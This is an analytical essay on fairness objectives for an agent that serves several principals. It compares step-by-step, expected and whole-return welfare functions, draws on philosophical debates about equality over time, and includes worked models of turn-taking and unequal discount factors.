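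The normalised weights matter when a designer replaces Nash welfare with the sum of logarithms. Suppose both principals get 2 at every step, so each has a raw return of 20. The sum of the logarithms of the returns is about 6.0, but the discounted sum of the logarithms of the rewards is about 13.9. With weights that add up to 1, both are about 1.4.

Step-by-step Nash welfare is thus a lower bound on the Nash welfare of whole returns, so an agent that reaches 0.4 on the first has reached at least 0.4 on the second. But the policy with the highest lower bound need not be a good one. Alternation has a lower bound of 0 but a whole-return welfare of 0.499, and an agent that considers only the bound chooses sharing instead.

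### When a good total hides a bad stretch

Comparing whole returns can also miss long periods in which a principal gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives the good to A for the first seven steps and to B after that. A's return is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.522, and B's is about 0.478. These returns are slightly more equal than those from alternation, so Nash, max-min and Gini welfare all rank this schedule above strict turn-taking. Yet B gets nothing for the first seven steps, which could be fatal if the good is a day's supply of insulin, and A gets nothing from step 7 onwards.

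In a discounted return, rewards at different times are substitutes, and the discount factor sets the exchange rate between them. This is reasonable for a principal who can save in good times and borrow in bad ones. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, quote the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a low income identifies someone as poor only if it is a fair estimate of income over a lifetime or a large part of one. A principal who can't save or borrow has to live on each step's reward, so a high return is poor evidence that the principal had enough at every step.

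The insulin case may show only that the rewards are wrong, so moving the welfare function may not be the right remedy. A reward should measure what a principal gains. If a missed week is fatal, the model should include a state in which B is dead and receives nothing more.

In milder cases, it is enough to use a curved reward function, such as the square root of the amount each principal receives. The indivisible good is still worth 1, but an amount of 0.4 is now worth 0.63. Sharing at every step gives both principals a return of 0.63, more than either gets from alternation, so an agent that maximises the Nash welfare of whole returns will share. The agent still ranks alternation (0.499) above giving A everything (0), which it couldn't do using step-by-step welfare.

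Much of the argument for judging each time step separately is therefore an argument for better reward functions. Two reasons for step-by-step welfare remain. First, the designer may have only a record of deliveries or doses and not know how much a gap harms each principal. Second, inequality at a given moment may be objectionable in itself, even if removing it would make nobody's life better as a whole. Philosophers have debated this second possibility since the late 1980s.

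### Equality over whole lives or at each time

Egalitarian philosophers usually hold that people's whole lives should be equal. Galanis and Veneziani cite Thomas Nagel, who is concerned with the prospective quality of people's lives "from birth to death". They credit Dennis McKerlie with challenging this view in a 1989 article. If only whole lives matter, even severe inequality within a period is unobjectionable as long as a later inequality cancels it. McKerlie called this "changing places egalitarianism".

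*Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel, 1997) quotes a case from Larry Temkin. Job1 is healthy, rich, loved and at peace, while Job2 is a sick, penniless beggar who has lost everyone close to him. After forty years they swap circumstances. Their lives are equally good as wholes, but many people still feel that something was wrong throughout.

McKerlie proposed that egalitarians look at inequality between people at the same time. This proposal has the same problem as step-by-step welfare. Galanis and Veneziani compare two populations over four periods. In the first, half the people receive (10, 10, 0, 0) and the other half (0, 0, 10, 10), which is turn-taking with longer turns. In the second, half receive 10 in every period and the rest receive nothing, which is like giving A everything. Each period contains the same inequality in both populations, so they are equally bad by a measure that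 adds up inequality period by period. Most people would say that the second is much worse.

Temkin concluded from such cases that each view is plausible in some and implausible in others, while Michael Huemer concluded that the conflict makes egalitarianism incoherent. Galanis and Veneziani reply that egalitarians should compare corresponding stages of life, such as one person's childhood with another's. This rules out changing places and avoids comparing the young with the old.

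In the turn-taking model both principals start at step 0, so they reach corresponding stages at the same time. Principals who arrive at different times reach them at different time steps. In one of Galanis and Veneziani's examples, everybody's welfare rises from 1 to 4 over four periods of life, whatever their date of birth. At any moment the old have more than the young, although all lives are identical. A delivery service that improves with each year of a customer's contract has the same structure. If welfare is computed at each time step, the gap between new and long-standing customers counts as unfair, though no customer seems to have reason to complain.

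Kappel thinks the examples should lead people to abandon equality for priority, the view that a benefit has greater moral value when it goes to someone worse off. This leaves open whether "worse off" means over a lifetime or at a particular time, and McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, distinguishes these two versions of the view.

In the turn-taking model, time-specific priority fails in the same way as step-by-step Gini welfare. Whoever gets the good would otherwise have nothing at that step, so the benefit has the same value whether it goes to A or B. But McKerlie describes a way to combine the two versions. The combined view values each benefit by how badly off the person is when it arrives, adds up these values over each life, and gives priority to the lives with low totals. The square-root example has this form, with the curve applied to the amount at each step and the welfare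 function applied to the totals.

Unequal City, which *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023) takes from the philosopher Bidadanure, is the hardest case for anyone who looks only at whole returns. The old live in miserable, overcrowded homes and the young in lovely, affluent ones, but the old once lived well too, and the young will end up in the same miserable homes. Many people object to this city even on the assumption that spreading the comforts evenly over each life would make nobody's life better. Under that assumption, better reward functions can't resolve the objection, because no principal's reward is wrong.

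Lippert-Rasmussen lists three explanations of the objection. People may care that everybody has enough at every time, that simultaneous segments of lives are equal, or that the old and the young relate to each other as equals. Bidadanure defends the last of these and rejects equality between segments because any choice of segment is arbitrary. In a passage that Jecker (2023) quotes, Bob is worse off than Anna over a period made up of four five-year segments, and nothing makes the long period a better choice than the short ones.

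The same objection applies to step-by-step welfare, because the designer decides how long a step lasts. If the agent in the turn-taking model treats each pair of steps as one, alternation gives A a weighted average reward of 0.526 within each pair and B one of 0.474. Step-by-step Nash welfare then rises from 0 to 0.499, although neither principal's rewards have changed. When an objective depends this heavily on the length of a step, the designer needs a reason for choosing that length, such as how long a patient can go without a dose.

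Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier article *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposes comparing the best segment of one life with the best segment of the other, the second-best with the second-best, and so on, regardless of when they occur. This distinguishes alternation, where each principal gets 1 in its best steps and 0 in its worst, from giving A everything. But by this measure, Job1 and Job2 are also equal, because each has forty good years and forty bad ones.

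A designer who worries that a principal may go without for too long can maximise the welfare of whole returns subject to a floor. For example, requiring that each principal get the good at least once in any two consecutive steps rules out the seven-step schedule and leaves only strict alternation. A milder option is to keep a running total for each principal and favour whoever is behind. Neither method requires the agent to treat alternation and permanent exclusion as equally bad.

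### A coin toss instead of turns

The same problem arises in a different form when returns are random. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that yields returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always yields slightly less than (0.5, 0.5), say (0.49, 0.49). The random policy is the coin toss from the discussion of Diamond. Its Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.5, but its expected Nash welfare is 0. For the certain policy, both values are 0.49. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns therefore selects the coin toss, while maximising expected Nash welfare selects the certain policy.

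The mathematics is the same as for turn-taking, with probabilities in the place of the discount weights. Jensen's inequality applied to runs implies that expected welfare never exceeds the welfare of expected returns. Together with the inequality over time, this gives one chain for any policy and any concave welfare function:

step-by-step welfare ≤ expected welfare ≤ welfare of expected returns

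Adding coin tosses to the turn-taking model shows how far apart the three can be. The table gives the Nash welfare of five policies.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare | Step-by-step welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 |
| Toss one coin; the winner gets the good forever | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0 |
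| Give each principal 0.4 at every step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the welfare of expected returns would toss a single coin to decide who gets everything rather than take turns starting with A. If a coin toss decides who goes first, alternation's score rises to 0.5, the same as the winner-takes-all coin, and no schedule that gives the good to one principal at each step can score higher. Under expected welfare, the winner-takes-all coin scores the same as giving A everything, and both forms of turn-taking rank near the top.

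Expected welfare looks like the better objective here, but it has the same weakness across runs that step-by-step welfare has across time steps. Under expected Nash welfare, guaranteed returns of (0.01, 0.01) rank above the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the coin toss gives each principal an expected return fifty times as high.

The two cases still differ, because B receives the good that makes up for its bad steps when it takes turns with A, whereas the loser of a single coin toss would be compensated only in a run that never happens. A designer can therefore consistently choose expected welfare, which adds up rewards over time before applying the welfare function but averages over runs only afterwards.

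### Two meanings of a fair policy

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and fair only on average. They also point out that expected welfare is a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, so a policy that scores high on the first must also score high on the second. The coin toss shows that the reverse can fail.

*Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, gives the fullest argument for this position. Its motivating case is a group of power plants that supply different parts of a city, where each neighbourhood needs its share every day and not just on average. In one of the paper's examples, policy A yields (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and policy B yields (8, 0) or (1, 7) with equal probability. Policy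 B has the higher expected return for both principals, (4.5, 3.5) against (4, 3), so it also has the higher Nash welfare of expected returns (3.97 against 3.46). Its expected Nash welfare is lower (1.32 against 3.31) because half of its runs leave the second principal with nothing. The paper uses the product of the returns without taking the root, which changes the numbers but not the rankings.

Another of their examples shows that remembering past rewards doesn't help if the objective averages returns before computing welfare. The second principal has already received 4 and the first has received nothing. A safe action brings the totals to (4, 4), while a gamble brings them to (0, 8) or (8, 1) with equal probability. The gamble's expected totals are (4, 4.5), so an agent that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns takes it (4.24 against 4), even though it has a record of past rewards.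 Maximising expected Nash welfare would instead favour the safe action (4 against 1.41).

Chouaki and colleagues concede that expected welfare can select a policy that gives everybody a lower expected return, a conflict that Harsanyi's theorem predicts. They suggest replacing Pareto optimality with stochastic dominance, under which a better policy must give at least as high a chance of reaching any given return. In the example with (8, 0) and (1, 7), neither policy dominates, because the rival policy has a higher best return and a lower worst return for each principal.

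The suggestion works only if dominance applies to the principals' returns jointly. Suppose one policy yields (1.1, 0) or (0, 1.1), each with probability one half, and a second yields (1, 1) or (0, 0) with the same probabilities. Each principal should prefer the first policy, because it offers an even chance of 1.1 rather than an even chance of 1. But expected Nash welfare is 0 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second. A defender of expected welfare therefore has to say that it is better for the group when the principals' returns are high or low together, even though this benefits no individual principal.

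Siddique, Li and colleagues (August 2026) take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on steering a trained agent towards Gini welfare without retraining it. They argue that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" and that a proper guarantee of fair treatment requires the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is non-linear. Non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ, but not why only the welfare of expected returns would be fair.

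A better argument for this claim starts from the transfer principle, which all sides accept. The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5). A policy that always yields (0.6, 0.4) would match them if 0.1 moved from the better-off principal to the worse-off one. If the principle applies to expected returns, the coin toss must therefore rank higher. Expected Gini welfare with weights 2/3 and 1/3 ranks it lower, at 0.33 against 0.47, and so violates the principle.

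The other side can use the same principle. In the coin toss, moving 0.5 from the winner to the loser in every run makes the result always (0.5, 0.5). If the principle applies to the returns of each run, this transfer must be an improvement. The welfare of expected returns is 0.5 both before and after the transfer, so that objective then violates the principle too.

Each side is right about the quantity it measures. Siddique, Li and colleagues consider a policy fair if the principals' prospects are balanced before the run starts, while Fan and Chouaki and their colleagues consider it fair if the principals' results are balanced when the run is over. Diamond's coin is fair by the first standard but unfair by the second.

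The method in the August 2026 paper does not maximise the objective that the paper defends. It keeps a running total for each principal and rewards the agent at each step for the increase in the Gini welfare of these totals. Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and the increases add up to the welfare of the final totals. The agent therefore maximises expected welfare, the average of this final welfare over runs. This differs from the welfare of expected returns, although the paper's theorem describes the two as equivalent. In the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the new rewards average 1/3, while the welfare of expected returns is 1/2.

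In one of its experiments, the paper trains on expected welfare but reports the welfare of expected returns, which it computes by averaging the returns before applying the welfare function. Because expected welfare is a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, training on it is a defensible way to improve the reported score. This choice provides no evidence that balanced prospects are the right standard.

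Maximizing expected welfare doesn't guarantee a balanced result in every run either. Suppose one policy yields (1, 1) nine times in ten and (1, 0) otherwise, and another always yields (0.8, 0.8). Expected Nash welfare is 0.9 for the risky policy and 0.8 for the safe one, so the agent chooses the risky policy, which leaves the second principal with nothing in one run out of ten. A designer who can't accept this needs a constraint on individual runs, or an objective based on the worst run.

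The choice is easier when the same principals return for run after run. If a fair coin decides each day which of two neighbourhoods gets electricity, each neighbourhood has power on 40 to 60 of the first 100 days with probability about 96%. The average over runs is then close to what the neighbourhoods receive, and the dispute over runs becomes the dispute over time again, with each day as a time step. Electricity is hard to store, so there is a good case for judging each day separately. For a household that tosses a coin over dessert each evening, the average is probably enough. A patient with one chance at a transplant gets no further runs, so the average describes only the patient's chances before the decision.

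## A worked model with unequal patience: which principal each rule favours

In the turn-taking model, both principals had a discount factor of 0.9. When the factors differ, the agent can exploit the difference, because the same delay can greatly reduce one principal's discounted return while only slightly reducing the other's.

Suppose at every step the agent divides one unit of a good, such as an hour of machine time, between an impatient principal with discount factor 0.5 and a patient principal with discount factor 0.9. Each principal's reward equals the amount it receives. Nothing in the model is random, so the welfare of expected returns equals expected welfare. The figures are calculated directly from the model, not taken from a published study.

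Write xₜ for the impatient principal's share at step t. The normalised returns are:

impatient: 0.5x₀ + 0.25x₁ + 0.125x₂ + …

patient: 0.1(1 − x₀) + 0.09(1 − x₁) + 0.081(1 − x₂) + …

A principal that gets every unit has a normalised return of 1, so the normalised return is the fraction of the whole stream's value that a principal receives, as that principal measures value. Below, we say that a rule favours the principal with the higher fraction under it.

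### The impatient principal first, the patient one afterwards

An equal split at every step gives each principal 0.5. The agent can improve on this by moving 0.1 units from the patient principal to the impatient one at step 0 and moving 0.2 units back at step 1. In returns discounted to step 0, the impatient principal gains 0.1 and loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it breaks even. The patient principal loses 0.1 and gains 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

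This trade works because the ratio of the two discount weights, 0.9ᵗ/0.5ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ, keeps rising (1, 1.8, 3.24, 5.83 and so on). Whenever the patient principal gets something at one step and the impatient principal gets something at a later step, a similar trade helps the patient principal without hurting the impatient one. A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for the other, so an efficient plan must give the impatient principal everything up to some step and the patient principal everything afterwards, with at most one shared step in between.

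Choosing a welfare function for whole returns then amounts to choosing k, the number of steps that the impatient principal gets. The impatient principal's normalised return is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, and the patient principal's is 0.9ᵏ.

| k | Impatient | Patient | Average | Nash | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.779 | 0.75 |
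| 3 | 0.875 | 0.729 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.656 | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.590 | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.590 |

If the principals had equal discount factors, the ratio of the weights would stay at 1, no trade over time could help anybody, and the normalised returns of every plan without waste would add up to 1. In this model, they add up to 1.604 at k = 3.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) describe this effect in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, which studies two players who play the same game repeatedly. If the players are equally patient, the payoffs they can reach over the whole game are exactly the averages of the payoffs available in a single round. If their patience differs, they can trade payoffs across time and typically reach combinations that are not such averages. In the sharing model, the averages are the pairs of returns that add up to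 1. A stationary policy can do no better than these, because each principal's share stays the same at every step, so the early-late plan needs a counting policy.

Lehrer and Pauzner also find that self-interested players cannot sustain every such trade, however patient they are. In the sharing model, for example, the impatient party collects first and is then supposed to accept nothing. A single agent that controls the good removes this problem as long as it keeps to its original plan. An agent that replans at every step may not keep to it, which is a separate problem.

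*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) analyses a group that shares a flow of income, where each member benefits less from extra income the more they already have. It shows that efficient sharing gives the more impatient members a larger share early on, which then shrinks over time. If two members respond to fluctuations in the same way, the less patient member's share falls faster whenever their shares are equal. The paper cites estimates of individual discount rates between 0 and 70% a year, from a study of military downsizing, so large differences in patience occur in practice.

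One of their examples is close to the sharing model. It has two members with discount rates of 20% and 5% a year, and weights each member's lifetime utility by that member's discount rate. In continuous time, this is the same as adding up the normalised returns. As the members' utility becomes linear, the gradual handover turns into a single switch after ln(20/5)/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 9.2 years. If the good flows continuously, the same formula gives 3.2 steps for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, close to the three steps that maximise the average in the table.

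The group also has no constant discount factor. Under the three-step plan, an extra unit at step 0, 1 or 2 would go to the impatient principal and add 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 to the sum of normalised returns. From step 3 onwards, it would go to the patient principal and add 0.0729, 0.0656 and so on. Its value halves with each early step but falls by only 10% with each later one. No single δ in step-by-step welfare reproduces that pattern. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that one should usually expect a group's discount rate to decline when every member's own rate is constant.

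The same pattern appears in other models with unequal discount factors. In Pitis's example with work and play as objectives, the plan with the highest sum of raw returns is to play for one step and work from then on. In Bahmani and colleagues' hotel example, the best plan is to delay a long-term investment for two steps.

### Normalised returns: two or three steps

Under Nash welfare, the impatient principal gets exactly three steps. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for checking this. An allocation maximises Nash welfare if and only if each piece goes to a party for whom it is worth the largest share of the total value that party receives. At step 2, the unit is worth 0.125/0.875, or 14.3%, of the impatient principal's return and 0.081/0.729, or 11.1%, of the patient principal's. At step 3, the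 figures are 7.1% and 10%, so the agent should switch to the patient principal at that step.

Utilitarian welfare selects the same plan as Nash welfare. The agent gives a unit to the impatient principal as long as 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ exceeds 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, or equivalently 1.8ᵗ is below 5, which holds at steps 0, 1 and 2. The two rules agree partly by coincidence. With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, utilitarian welfare gives the less patient principal six steps and Nash welfare gives it five.

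Max-min welfare equalises the two normalised returns. If the impatient principal gets the first two steps, its return is 0.75 and the patient principal's is 0.81. Getting all of the third step (step 2) would put the impatient principal ahead, so the agent gives it only a fraction f of that step. Solving 0.75 + 0.125f = 0.81 − 0.081f gives f = 0.291. The impatient principal therefore gets about 2.29 steps, and both returns are 0.786.

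Which of these plans maximises Gini welfare depends on the weights. Once the impatient principal is ahead, giving it more of step 2 raises its return by 0.125 per unit and lowers the worse-off principal's by 0.081. If w is the weight on the worse-off principal, this increases welfare when 0.125(1 − w) exceeds 0.081w, which requires w to be below about 0.607. Weights of 5/9 and 4/9 therefore give the three-step plan, while 2/3 and 1/3 give the max-min plan.

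None of these rules favours the patient principal, although that principal ends up with nearly all of the good. The impatient principal is easy to satisfy, since three steps give it 87.5% of its maximum return, and giving them up reduces the patient principal's return by only 27.1% of its own maximum. The conflict is milder still when patience is very unequal. If the patient principal's discount factor is 0.99, Nash welfare gives the impatient principal six steps, and the returns are 0.984 for the impatient principal and 0.941 for the patient one.

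Neither principal would want to swap shares under the three-step plan. The impatient principal would value the other's share at 0.125 and the patient principal would value the other's at 0.271, in each case less than their own. Bei and colleagues note that maximising Nash welfare always has this property, known as envy-freeness. Checking for it requires only comparing each principal's own valuations of the two shares, so it is useful when the choice of units is in dispute.

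### Raw returns: one step or fifteen

Without normalisation, the impatient and patient principals' returns are two and ten times their normalised values, respectively. This rescaling does not affect which plan maximises Nash welfare, so that plan still has three steps. The plans chosen under the other rules change considerably, in opposite directions.

Under the sum of raw returns, a unit at step t adds 0.5ᵗ if it goes to the impatient principal and 0.9ᵗ if it goes to the patient one. These amounts are equal at step 0, but the patient principal's is larger at every later step, so maximising the sum gives the patient principal every unit after the first. The sum is 10 whoever gets the first unit. If the impatient principal gets it, its normalised return is 0.5 and the patient principal's is 0.9; otherwise, the impatient principal gets nothing.

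Max-min welfare on raw returns instead strongly favours the impatient principal, whose raw return cannot exceed 2, while the patient principal's could reach 10. To equalise the two, the agent gives the impatient principal the good for about 15.3 steps, which reduces the patient principal's return to about 2. The normalised returns are then 1.0 for the impatient principal and 0.2 for the patient one.

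Most of those 15.3 steps add almost nothing to the impatient principal's return. The unit at step 14 adds 0.00003 to its normalised return but would have added 0.023 to the patient principal's, about 750 times as much. Compared with the three-step plan, the patient principal loses 0.529 and the impatient one gains 0.125. The patient principal would value the other's share at 0.8, four times its own, so the plan is far from envy-free.

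Normalising reverses which principal each rule favours because it shrinks the patient principal's returns fivefold relative to the impatient one's. The sum favours a principal with larger returns, since each unit of the good it receives adds more to the total. Max-min welfare favours the principal with the lower return, because that principal counts as worse off. After normalising, the patient principal therefore gets two fewer steps under the sum and thirteen more under max-min welfare.

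Gini welfare on raw returns falls between the two. Let w be the weight on the worse-off principal. As long as the impatient principal has the smaller raw return, it gets step t if w/(1 − w) exceeds 1.8ᵗ. It gets one step with weights 5/9 and 4/9, whose ratio is 1.25. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, whose ratio is 2, it gets two steps, and the normalised returns are 0.75 for the impatient principal and 0.81 for the patient one. Both weightings favour the patient principal. The max-min plan is best only when w exceeds about 0.99985, so a designer who expects a moderately egalitarian Gini function to behave like max-min welfare could be badly wrong on raw returns.

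The best plan in Pitis's example also depends on normalisation. With summed raw returns, the best plan is to play for one step before switching to work. With summed normalised returns, it is to play for four.

The choice between raw and normalised returns probably depends on what the discount factors represent. If they are the probabilities that each principal is still a customer at the next step, the impatient principal stays for 2 steps on average and the patient one for 10. A raw return is then the expected amount of the good that a principal is still there to use, so a designer who wants as little as possible to go to departed customers has a good reason to add up raw returns. If the factors instead express how strongly two permanent customers dislike waiting, the patient principal's larger total is an artefact of the formula, and normalised returns seem the better choice. Max-min welfare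 on raw returns is hard to defend even when the factors are probabilities of staying, since it limits the patient principal to the return of someone who will probably leave soon.

### A laboratory test of the trade

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people find the early-late plan on their own. Their 204 participants played in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate on giving either player 6 points and the other 1, and both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. The experimenters set each player's patience by ending that player's participation at random, independently of the partner's, so a player with a discount factor of 0.3 had a 30% chance of continuing after each round. The players could chat before each game.

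When both players had a factor of 0.9, 91% of games followed strict turn-taking, with most pairs alternating every round. When one player had 0.9 and the other 0.3, only 1% of games followed turn-taking and 93% followed an early-late plan. With the closer factors of 0.4 and 0.3, 39% followed turn-taking and 22% an early-late plan. This is quite strong evidence that a large difference in patience makes the trade easy to see, at least for people who can talk before playing.

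The length of the first phase is harder to interpret. Agranov and colleagues calculate from normalised payoffs that the efficient plan gives the impatient player the high payoff for two rounds. Of the pairs that traded, 29% chose two rounds and 70% chose three.

Neither Nash nor max-min welfare on normalised payoffs explains the third round, since both select two rounds among plans with a whole number of rounds. But the experimenters paid participants for the points they accumulated while active, which are raw returns. Under the two-round plan, the impatient player expects 7.9 points and the patient one 50.5. A third round raises the impatient player's expected return by 0.45 points and lowers the patient player's by 4.05. Pairs may have wanted to narrow the gap a little, though fewer than 5% of participants in this treatment mentioned fairness when they explained their choices. Three may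 also have seemed a convenient number to people who had no time to calculate.

### Welfare at each step

An agent that maximises welfare separately at each step cannot find the trade. Nash, max-min and Gini welfare each rank an equal split highest at every step, so both principals end up with 0.5. The three-step plan gives both principals more, and the max-min plan gives each of them 57% more. Utilitarian welfare applied at each step doesn't identify the trade either, because every division of one unit has the same total, so the agent is indifferent among all plans without waste.

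The principals' discount factors do not enter this calculation, and the designer's δ only sets how much weight each step's welfare gets relative to the others. The agent's actions at one step do not affect the good available at the next, so every δ leads to the same equal split. If the principals were equally patient, an equal split of a divisible good would be efficient, so the whole loss here comes from ignoring the difference in their patience.

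Unequal patience also breaks the chain of inequalities that held under a common discount factor. Step-by-step welfare can now exceed the welfare of whole returns, so a high step-by-step score no longer guarantees high welfare of the returns. Suppose the agent splits the good equally for three steps and throws it away afterwards. With δ = 0.5 and normalised weights, step-by-step Nash welfare is 0.438. The normalised returns are 0.438 and 0.136, so their Nash welfare is only 0.243.

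A designer might try to bring patience back in by discounting each reward with its owner's factor before applying the welfare function. For Nash welfare this only amounts to a particular choice of δ, so the equal split stands. For max-min welfare it makes matters worse. At step t the agent now equalises 0.5ᵗxₜ and 0.9ᵗ(1 − xₜ), which gives the impatient principal a share of

xₜ = 1.8ᵗ/(1 + 1.8ᵗ)

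The rule gives the impatient principal 50% of the good at step 0, 64% at step 1, 76% at step 2 and 95% at step 5. The impatient principal discounts later rewards more heavily, so the rule keeps raising its share to compensate. This reverses the efficient order, in which the impatient principal receives the good first. The normalised returns are about 0.618 for the impatient principal and 0.124 for the patient one.

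Normalising the discounted rewards first gives both principals the same return, but only 0.280. Both are worse off than under the equal split that ignores patience, even though the agent wastes none of the good. Of the rules in this model, this one shows most clearly that equal returns can be a poor sign of fair treatment.

### Misreported patience

A principal who reports its own discount factor to the agent may not be honest. The table shows the results when the agent maximises the Nash welfare of the returns calculated with the reported factors. The last two columns show the returns calculated with the true factors, 0.5 and 0.9.

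| Reports | Steps for the impatient principal | Impatient | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3 | 0.875 | 0.729 |
| Patient claims 0.8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Patient claims 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.505 | 0.898 |
| Patient claims 0.49 | all except step 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Impatient claims 0.6 | 3.46 | 0.904 | 0.695 |
| Impatient claims 0.89 | 6.40 | 0.987 | 0.510 |
| Patient claims 0.8, impatient claims 0.6 | 2.28 | 0.785 | 0.788 |

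The patient principal gains by claiming to be less patient. A principal with a factor of 0.9 loses 27% of its maximum by giving up three steps, while one with a factor of 0.8 loses 49%. Nash welfare compares losses in proportion to each principal's maximum, so the patient principal gets the third step back by making this claim.

The impatient principal gains by claiming to be more patient, because it then appears to need more steps to reach the same fraction of its maximum. It has less to gain than the patient principal, since its return is 0.875 when it reports honestly and can't exceed 1. Claiming a discount factor of 0.89 raises its return by 13% and cuts the patient principal's by 30%. The patient principal's claim of 0.51 cuts the impatient principal's return by 42%.

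In bargaining, the incentive may instead be to appear patient. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) reports experimental evidence that patience is a significant source of bargaining power when disagreement delays the payoffs. A bargainer who loses little by waiting can refuse a bad offer. The principals in the sharing model can't refuse anything, so patience only reduces the loss from making the patient one wait.

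Bei and colleagues prove that under Nash welfare no party can more than double the value of its share by misreporting its values, and their result applies here if one cuts the model off after many steps. Misreporting a discount factor gains less. The patient principal can raise its return by at most about 23%, and only by claiming a factor barely above the impatient principal's. Bei and colleagues also argue that profitable lies require information about the other parties that is hard to get. The rows for 0.51 and 0.49 show the risk, since a claim just below the impatient principal's factor reverses the order of service and leaves the patient principal with 0.1.

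As long as the reports rank the principals correctly by patience, a lie changes only the switch point, and the resulting plan is still efficient. But the lie transfers value away from the principal who told the truth.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, point out that without payments no truthful procedure can always deliver the Nash allocation, even with two parties and two goods. Their Partial Allocation mechanism makes honesty optimal by discarding some of the goods, and it guarantees each party at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its Nash value. As *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes it, the mechanism finds the Nash allocation and then gives each party a fraction of its Nash share. That fraction is the product of the other parties' utilities divided by what the product would be if the party were absent.

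In the sharing model, the patient principal's discounted return is 0.729 when the impatient principal is present and 1 when it is absent, so the impatient principal keeps 72.9% of each of its three units. By the same calculation, the patient principal keeps 87.5% of its share. Each ends up with a return of 0.875 × 0.729, or about 0.638.

Neither principal gains by lying about its patience, because each principal's return is now the product of both returns, and an honest report leads the agent to choose the plan that maximises that product. If the patient principal claims 0.8, its return falls from 0.638 to 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.608. An equal split at every step also removes any gain from lying about patience, since it ignores the reports, but it gives each principal only 0.5. The truthful mechanism leaves both principals better off than an equal split, even though it wastes part of the good at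 every step.

### The rules side by side

The table gives normalised returns, even for rules that the agent applies to raw returns. "Early" means that the impatient principal gets the good for the stated number of steps and the patient one gets it afterwards.

| Rule | Plan | Impatient | Patient | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, raw or normalised returns | early, 3 steps | 0.875 | 0.729 | impatient |
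| Utilitarian, normalised | early, 3 steps | 0.875 | 0.729 | impatient |
| Gini 5/9 and 4/9, normalised | early, 3 steps | 0.875 | 0.729 | impatient |
| Gini 2/3 and 1/3, normalised | early, 2.29 steps | 0.786 | 0.786 | neither |
| Max-min, normalised | early, 2.29 steps | 0.786 | 0.786 | neither |
| Utilitarian, raw | early, at most 1 step | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1 | patient |
| Gini 5/9 and 4/9, raw | early, 1 step | 0.5 | 0.9 | patient |
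| Gini 2/3 and 1/3, raw | early, 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.81 | patient |
| Max-min, raw | early, 15.3 steps | 1.000 | 0.200 | impatient |
| Nash, max-min or Gini at each step | equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| Max-min at each step, discounted rewards | growing share for the impatient principal | 0.618 | 0.124 | impatient |
| Same, normalised discounted rewards | growing share for the impatient principal | 0.280 | 0.280 | neither |
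| Partial Allocation mechanism | early, 3 steps, with waste | 0.638 | 0.638 | neither |

Some of these results depend on the good being divisible. The three-step plan never splits a unit, so it still maximises Nash and utilitarian welfare when the good is indivisible. The max-min plan splits a unit, so it is ruled out if each unit must go to one principal. The best plan under max-min welfare on normalised returns then gives the impatient principal steps 0, 1 and 6, for returns of 0.758 and 0.757. This plan is efficient among those that don't split units, but it goes back to the impatient principal after serving the patient one for four steps, so the rule that every efficient plan has a single switch fails for indivisible goods.

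Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, allocate one indivisible prize per step between a patient and an impatient player. If the patient player's discount factor is at least 0.5, the impatient player's best achievable return is a nowhere continuous function of the patient player's return. A tiny change in the return that the agent must guarantee the patient principal can therefore require a completely different schedule. Their proof covers the factors 0.5 and 0.9 directly, and for such pairs of factors, no continuous path within the set of achievable returns connects any two of its points.

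Lotteries can equalise the returns, but only for a designer who accepts equality in expectation. If the impatient principal gets step 2 with probability 0.291, both expected returns are 0.786 again. But in each run the worse-off principal gets either 0.75 or 0.729, so expected max-min welfare is 0.744. An agent that maximises expected welfare would therefore choose the odd schedule with step 6, which guarantees a welfare of 0.757. The equal split under step-by-step welfare also needs a divisible good, as the turn-taking model showed.

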